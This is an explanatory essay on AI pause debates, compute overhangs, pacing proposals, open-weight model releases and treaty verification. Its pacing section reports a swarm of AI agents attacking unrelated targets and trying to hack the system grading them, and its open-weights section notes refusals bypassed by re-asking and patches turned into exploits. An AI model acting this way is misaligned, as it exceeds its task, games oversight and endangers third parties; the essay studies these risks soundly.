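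A long timeline could even favour a longer pause. Bostrom thinks medicine is more likely to greatly slow ageing before AGI if AGI is several decades away. Fewer people would then die during a pause, so it could be worth waiting longer for a safer launch.

### Compute that piles up

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, development might move into secret military projects, or a temporary halt might become permanent. A pause could also create an overhang, a stock of unused resources that lets AI advance very quickly once the pause ends. Chipmakers and algorithm researchers may keep making progress while developers are barred from training larger models, and developers can then use all of it at once when the ban ends.

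The size of the jump depends on the length of the halt. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 1.6-fold in six months and almost 100-fold in five years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is 2.7-fold in six months and more than 20,000-fold in five years. The five-year figure is probably too high, because a halt would slow research on algorithms too. The six-month figure is modest, because the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold every six months, not counting better algorithms.

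An overhang cancels some of the delay from a halt. It doesn't on its own make dangerous AI arrive sooner than it would have without the halt, because developers who resume have no more chips than they would have had by then anyway. But it does make the steps between models larger, so people have fewer chances to learn from weaker systems before they face much stronger ones. In the extreme case, a halt lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can enforce it.

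Overhangs are therefore a bigger problem on long timelines. A halt that starts in 2026 and is still in force when dangerous AI becomes possible lasts a year or two on a short timeline, but decades on a long one. Investors might buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train larger models with them. But under the halt that Lifland and colleagues describe, companies would still have a reason to buy chips, because they could sell access to their existing models.

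One way to limit the problem is to restrict the use of new models instead of their training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything but safety tests. The proposal allows training to continue during the wait, partly because delaying it would create an algorithmic overhang.

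### Spending the lead

A country that halts alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month American halt would then use up at least half of the lead, and possibly all of it. If the United States uses up its lead on a halt today, it may have none left for a halt just before dangerous capabilities emerge. On a short timeline, it may not have time to rebuild that lead.

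A slowdown might hurt the United States less than this, for two reasons. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage matters more as AI takes over more research, so the United States could catch up quickly after a slowdown.

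Parrack's argument is stronger for a slowdown soon than for one in 15 years, when China may have far more chips of its own. It also depends on the United States keeping its export controls and on American companies being able to use their compute about as effectively as China would. If China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, a possibility Parrack considers, the nine-to-one ratio would overstate the advantage of any single American company.

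### The pacing debate of late 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a September essay on the same theme, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

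He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step.

The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order would benefit whichever one is ahead. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the rules, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

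Amodei (2026) called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, and listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

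Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If safety research fell behind, such a rule would amount to a conditional pause.

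The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which supports much of the proposed legislation but disagrees about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but the AI Futures Project thinks that would take many years of slowdown. This is far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

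The two sides therefore disagree more about how long it will take to make AI safe than about when dangerous AI might arrive. If one or two years of research are enough, the United States' present lead might give it the time it needs. But if the work takes ten years, a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time, and the best reason to pause now is to help start negotiations.

The main objection from people close to the American government is competition with China. David Sacks's warning against "bureaucratic controls" applies to mandatory pacing as much as to other rules for American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on this point because he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that good management and moderate caution will make superintelligence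 safe.

### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the table, "full automation of AI research" means the group's "superhuman AI researcher" milestone.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
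| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research | About a year |

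Delaying one training run has little effect because the company's staff can still test new algorithms, improve existing AI systems and prepare for the next run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company delayed by six weeks can lose its place in the race without much change in when dangerous AI arrives.

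Under a waiting period, researchers keep using the best model whose wait is over. How much this slows them depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every year, a model two months old would have about 89% of the newest model's capability. If it doubled every two months, the older model would have only half. A waiting period therefore slows research more when AI is improving quickly, and each delayed model also delays the models it would have helped to build. This probably explains why the estimated delays grow for later milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days under a 60-day wait and 37 days under a 14-day one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

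These numbers are much less certain than they look. They are the middle values of wide distributions, and the estimates for the 60- to 90-day period assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so it would probably gain less time. Gould and Bostock's results don't confirm the AI Futures Project's, because both come from the same forecasting model. An earlier version of that forecasting model badly underestimated this year's acceleration, so the current one may also be wrong about what happens when researchers have to use older AI.

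The largest delay in the table comes from limiting research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log everything that runs on their chips, sort it into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the shares for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Capping capabilities research at 15% would free most of that 64% for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define. They also think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

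*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post by two members of the AI Futures Project, rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It considers combining the two ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits.

Waiting periods are the safer choice if timelines turn out to be long. Making researchers use a slightly older model has almost no downside while AI contributes little to AI research. A compute cap, by contrast, slows capabilities research from the first day, however far away the danger is, although customers get more use out of existing models in return.

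Companies could also move compute from serving customers to safety research, which would not delay AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe during takeoff while limiting what customers lose. In the main version of the model, moving compute this way, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. If this is right, moving compute would provide much of the benefit of a slowdown without slowing development. But the result assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If the research mainly needs time, for instance to watch how systems behave over months, extra compute is a poor substitute for a pause.

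### Is a pause robust to timelines?

Elmore claims that a pause works in many scenarios because it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4. Michael Dickens, replying to *Enough about AI timelines*, agrees that slowing down works in more possible futures than any other plan, especially if a treaty makes all developers slow down together.

Elmore is probably right for moderate changes in the date. If someone thinks that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, that safety research will progress during a halt and that rivals will halt too, they have good reason to support a halt whether the danger is three years away or seven. David Manheim, who is sceptical of many timeline-based arguments, says that policies for existential risk or mass unemployment would be the same with five years left or seven.

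The case for halting AI development now is much weaker if the danger is 20 years away. PauseAI US wants a halt until it is safe to proceed. If regulators apply that condition to the next generation of models and those models turn out to be harmless, the halt ends early and gives no protection when dangerous ones arrive. If regulators instead wait until someone can show that superintelligence is safe, the halt may have to last for decades, with benefits lost and compute left unused. People who think the risk is very high, or who give great weight to future generations, may still accept a halt that long, but their support depends on those beliefs and not on a halt working equally well whenever the danger arrives.

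People also disagree about how an early push for a pause would affect political support. The researcher Carl Shulman worries that pushing too early could spoil the chance of getting a pause when AI is improving extremely quickly. Elmore thinks trying to time the request is overcomplicated, and that people will respond better to an alarming incident if they already know about the idea. Another reply quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who notes that American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to gain influence rather than use it up.

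Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt today would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that a halt just before dangerous capability would lower it by 4 points but has only a 50% chance of happening. If Shulman is right and the early halt cuts that 50% to 20%, the loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points outweighs the 1-point benefit. If Hubinger is right and the early halt raises it to 70%, the benefit grows by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. Success in Congress is only loosely comparable, however, because voters may come to see a halt as pointless, especially on a long timeline, and it may then not count as a success.

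Recent events are some evidence for Elmore's view on campaigning. Calls for a pause in 2023 failed, but three years later more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to pace AI, so the early calls evidently didn't use up all the support. However, a failed call does much less damage than a halt that a government imposes too soon, and we can't infer from these events how voters would react to such a halt.

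Even campaigners need timelines for some decisions. A forum user called calebp points out that timelines affect how quickly a campaign should spend its money and whether warning incidents will come in time. Another, tlevin, notes that timelines affect whether the current American administration will make the important decisions. A third, GideonF, thinks governments won't agree to a pause until the public cares much more about AI, so campaigning now mainly prepares for that moment. On that view, campaigners can start today even if the right time for a pause is years away.

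## Should the weights of powerful models be released?

A company that has trained a model can keep its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. The case for publishing is usually weaker the closer transformative AI is. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave an early version of this argument by judging openness separately for the short, medium and long term.

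### Bostrom's three horizons

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research, not trained models. He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short term, because it lets more people use existing techniques and copying software costs almost nothing. He expected the gain to be small, since so much was already public.

Bostrom was less sure about the medium term, which is long enough for new research to reach the market. A company that can't keep its ideas private may spend less on research. His best guess was that a company choosing to be more open would speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm. He couldn't tell whether a rule pushing every developer towards openness would speed up progress or slow it down.

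Bostrom's main long-term worry was a close race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, a leading developer can't stop for six months to finish its safety work without losing the lead to someone less careful. Nor can it use a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. But with openness, outside researchers might notice dangers that the developer overlooks, and a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom reached no firm overall verdict, but he thought a closer race would probably increase existential risk.

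Bostrom's horizons describe when the effects of openness appear, not when AI arrives, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 already has to weigh the effects he calls long-term. Bostrom also considers the case where advanced AI is far off. Anything developers publish today would then have spread widely before the final stage of the race, so being open early would have little downside. A developer could start open and close later, but a company that can close whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

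OpenAI's founders discussed a similar plan. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He feared that if takeoff was fast, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use the published work to build an unsafe AI.

### Why nobody can undo a release

People who use a closed model send their requests to its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because users then have their own copies. Developers can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away.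 Sometimes even retraining is unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A developer can withdraw a closed model from every user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Nobody could do that to Kimi K3, the Chinese model that did well in coding tests in July, because its users can run their own copies.

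A developer can delay releasing a model's weights but can't take them back after releasing them. This is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, though waiting also has drawbacks.

### Why the verdict can reverse

If transformative AI is close, releasing a leading model gives rivals and criminals nearly the best available AI before anyone has built defences against it. A rival government no longer has to steal the weights, and the developer can no longer slow down without losing its lead. Criminals could use the model to attack software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

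Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the incident with OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The imbalance may be worse in biology. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while building defences would take years at best.

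If transformative AI is far off, the benefits of release have more time to grow. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed, argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from depending on one provider. It also argues that outside researchers will find and fix more flaws. AISI agrees that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

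Open models also win users abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede open models to China unless it develops safer ones of its own. Such influence matters more if people will build on today's models for many years. Influence abroad is one reason Sullivan and Feldman favour open-sourcing safe versions of key systems if AI plateaus and copying is easy.

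A simple calculation shows when the verdict reverses. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a release does damage worth 4 before defences are ready, then brings benefits worth 1 and misuse worth *m* each year until transformative AI arrives. If that takes *T* years, the release is worth

*T* × (1 − *m*) − 4.

| Yearly misuse | Value if AI arrives in 2 years | Value if AI arrives in 10 years | Break-even arrival |
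|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +6 | 4 years |
| 0.6 | −3.2 | 0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | −4.4 | −6 | Never |

The recommendation on releasing weights reverses with a longer timeline only if the yearly benefits of release are greater than the yearly harm from misuse. Otherwise, a longer timeline makes release look worse.

### Accumulated misuse and concentrated power

Misuse could build up over a long timeline because published models stay available. New techniques may make a model better at hacking than it was at release, and cheaper hardware lets more people run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

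The harm from any single release probably fades as defenders fix the weaknesses it helps attackers exploit and better open models replace it. A policy of releasing every new model is riskier because each release may bring a new danger before people have dealt with the last one. Someone who expects long timelines can therefore welcome today's open models and still oppose a permanent commitment to openness.

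On short timelines, the main argument for release is that a few companies could otherwise gain enormous power. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's argument for founding OpenAI, that no small group can have "AI superpower" if everyone has AI. The industry letter adds that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that outsiders may not notice.

This argument is strongest if transformative AI is close, because a model published today may still be near the frontier when it arrives. By 2045 that model would be obsolete. But releasing weights is only a limited check on power, since running many copies takes a lot of chips. Bostrom expects that when everyone has the same algorithms, influence will depend more on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another under control, because systems built from the same code may share the same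 flaw.

Short timelines therefore increase both the danger of releasing weights and the value of release as a check on power. Even if they agree on timelines, people who mostly fear terrorism or loss of control will want to keep the weights closed, while people who mostly fear a corporate or government monopoly may want to publish them.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but rejects trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by securing power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

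Toner's argument rests on the falling cost of reproducing a capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

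The lag of open models behind closed ones gives a rough estimate of the buffer. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open model with the highest score on its index of general capabilities and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

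The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. This may be because their developers optimise more aggressively for public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
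| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI's shortest figure comes from narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The longer figure comes mainly from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected targets. AISI also warns that open models may not quickly match closed models' large jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

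Suppose a closed model first shows a new dangerous capability on 1 January 2027. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone can download an equivalent model from about 1 May. The table uses invented preparation times to show how long people would be exposed before each of three defences was ready.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month buffer | With a year's advance warning | With the warning and a year's delay in release |
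|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | 3 months | None | None | None |
| New security for hospital networks | 18 months | 14 months | 2 months | None |
| New vaccines and stockpiles | 36 months | 32 months | 20 months | 8 months |

The last two columns correspond to Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer. Better forecasts let people start work before the capability appears, and limited restrictions delay its spread. Every open developer that could reach the capability would have to respect such a delay, because it would end once any of them released a model with it.

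The buffer also depends on who releases the model. It exists because the leading companies keep their best models closed. If one of them published its strongest model, the buffer for that model's capabilities would disappear. Publishing a model no better than existing open ones hardly shortens the buffer.

The pace of AI progress matters more here than when transformative AI arrives, since none of these figures depends directly on the arrival date. If AI improves twice as fast, a four-month lag covers as much new capability as an eight-month lag did before, and defenders may face several new threats at once. Toner is pessimistic about our chances in such a world. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Short timelines often, but not always, come with rapid progress, so they tend to strengthen the case for keeping weights closed.

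### Releases and rules at the end of 2026

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In September, Hedlin's list included GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Western companies have since released large open models too. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test and cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so Ergo probably gives criminals little that they couldn't already download.

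The arrival of Kimi K3 in July set off a dispute in Washington. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials also discussed procurement limits and security warnings. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

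These measures would restrict the use of Chinese models, not their release. Amodei points out that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

Other proposals do concern release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, Congress had three major proposals that included this power, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer. When a block happens matters more for open weights, because a regulator can order a closed model offline after launch but has to stop an open one before anyone downloads it. Yet as of August,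 the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

Other proposals would promote or protect open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

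Amodei wants to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Whether to release a model would then depend on what it can do, not on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. For open weights, the testers would also have to consider what users could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Because most of the strongest open models come from China, an American law would not be enough. Amodei says the tests would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's support, which he thinks may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

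## Can international agreements arrive in time?

Rules for open models and a pause long enough to make superintelligence safe would both have to bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, so either would require an international agreement. The shorter the timeline, the more governments need an agreement and the less likely they are to finish it. On a two-year timeline, diplomats would have to work far faster than usual. They would have enough time on a twenty-year timeline, but leaders rarely give up something valuable to prevent a distant danger.

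However, governments negotiate faster when they are frightened, and rapid AI progress may frighten them. Much depends on whether they become alarmed before the danger arrives, and whether anyone has built the tools for checking compliance by then.

### How long treaties take

| Agreement | First talks | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 years |
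| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 years |
| SALT I | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 7 years |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 years |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, took five years from the first American and Soviet drafts, and Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958. China, which already had the bomb when the treaty was signed, didn't join until 1992. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that START I, which cut the American and Soviet arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. START I came into force three years later, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

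The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments negotiated it in nine months, but they had been discussing ozone since 1982 and had signed a framework convention in 1985. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could hope to sell substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, but they have no substitute to sell.

If talks on the text of an AI agreement began now, and it took as long from that point to enter into force as the Montreal Protocol did, it would be in force in early 2029. At START I's pace, it would be in force in about 2039. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, and Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038. The Montreal Protocol's pace would therefore be too slow for the AI Futures Project's forecast, and START I's would be too slow for both.

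Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can cooperate quickly when a threat is large enough. Talks on a nuclear test ban had dragged on since 1958, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Fear after the Cuban crisis made them willing to sign, and nine months later they finished a treaty in less than two weeks. They could finish that quickly only because they limited the treaty to tests they could already check, leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

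### Tools for checking compliance

An AI agreement has the same problem, because the United States and China are unlikely to hold back their own AI unless each can see that the other is doing so.

| Tool | What it shows | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | Little preparation |
| On-site inspections | How many chips a declared data centre holds | None, once inspectors have access |
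| Chip register | Where each sizeable cluster is | 120 days in one draft treaty |
| Monitoring devices added to existing data centres | What the chips are computing | Months to two years |
| Security features inside new chips | The same, in more detail | Several years |

The estimates for inspections and most of the hardware come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think engineers could design and test one type of add-on device in under two years, but most other tools need years of research first. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly conclude that in mid-2025 nobody could reliably verify rules about what data centres compute. They expect this to become possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons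 would remain very hard to verify even then, because armies won't let rivals examine their equipment.

Counting chips is much easier than finding out what they are doing, because a data centre's owner won't show customers' data or a secret model to a foreign inspector. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to check the chips' work without showing the inspector either. Small devices on the network cables copy the data passing between chips and turn them into hashes, short codes that can later confirm what the data were without revealing them. The owner keeps the data and the inspector receives the hashes. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer that reports only whether the chips broke a rule. The draft's goal is to use off-the-shelf parts and deploy the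 system within weeks or months, but nobody has yet tested it against a hostile government, so one to two years seems a safer guess.

How soon an agreement takes effect depends on the order of the work as well as its speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talks take 18 months, ratification another 12, and building and installing the verification devices 30. If governments take these steps one after another, the agreement starts working at the end of 2031. If engineers build and install the devices during the talks and ratification, it starts in mid-2029. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, which would keep a deal possible without committing anyone to one.

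### A different agreement for each timeline

If dangerous AI is one or two years away, governments would only have time to agree on an emergency halt between the United States and China. The rule would have to be crude, such as a ban on all large training runs, and the two sides would check compliance with inspectors, satellites and intelligence. These checks could work because the largest data centres give off distinctive heat and draw as much power as a small city. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that companies elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years, so other countries would soon have to join.

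With five to ten years left, the two governments could proceed in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible sequence, which begins with a joint declaration that might include a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The governments then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems each year and give notice of large training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test the monitoring devices on each other's data centres before the full agreement takes effect. Each step builds some trust for the next. If superintelligence arrives sooner, the governments may have got no further than exchanging reports.

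If timelines are long, countries have time to build institutions first. Countries approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, fourteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and gave the agency its best-known task. An AI agency could also start with a modest role. Harack and colleagues find that agreements to pool resources for a shared goal can already be verified, so a joint research centre would not have to wait for new hardware.

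Each design can do harm if its assumed timeline is wrong. An emergency halt signed 20 years too early would require large sacrifices without any visible danger, and a government that felt tricked into one halt would be slow to sign another. Building institutions slowly is harmful if AI arrives soon, because ministers may treat a new agency as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Staged talks would do the least harm of the three if the forecast is wrong, provided both governments are willing to skip stages in an emergency.

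### Plan A and Plan S

The most detailed proposal for a staged slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on parts of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. Both then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, so that neither gets ahead. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at the level of the most brilliant humans and set those systems to work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

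Companies would also have to make all their AI research public, so that nobody could hide a breakthrough. Dozens of firms would then catch up with the leaders, which would make it harder for one company to seize power. But publication would also give the newest methods to anyone with hidden chips.

The slowdown is not meant to last much longer than a decade, partly because arms-control deals tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown also gives hidden projects more time to advance, and training gets cheaper until a dangerous model no longer needs a large data centre.

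The AI Futures Project calls a stricter option Plan S and points to a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be registered and moved to a monitored facility within 120 days. The United States and China would run the system through a council, each with a veto. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

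The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, which is its most controversial feature. The reason is that efficiency gains shrink the cluster that regulators need to watch. If efficiency triples each year, that cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to a single chip in two and a half years, and inspectors cannot watch every owner of one chip. The ban's success depends on whether governments can stop the relevant specialists, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people, from making progress, including those who only need a pen and paper. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, but ideas would be much harder to detect than data centres.

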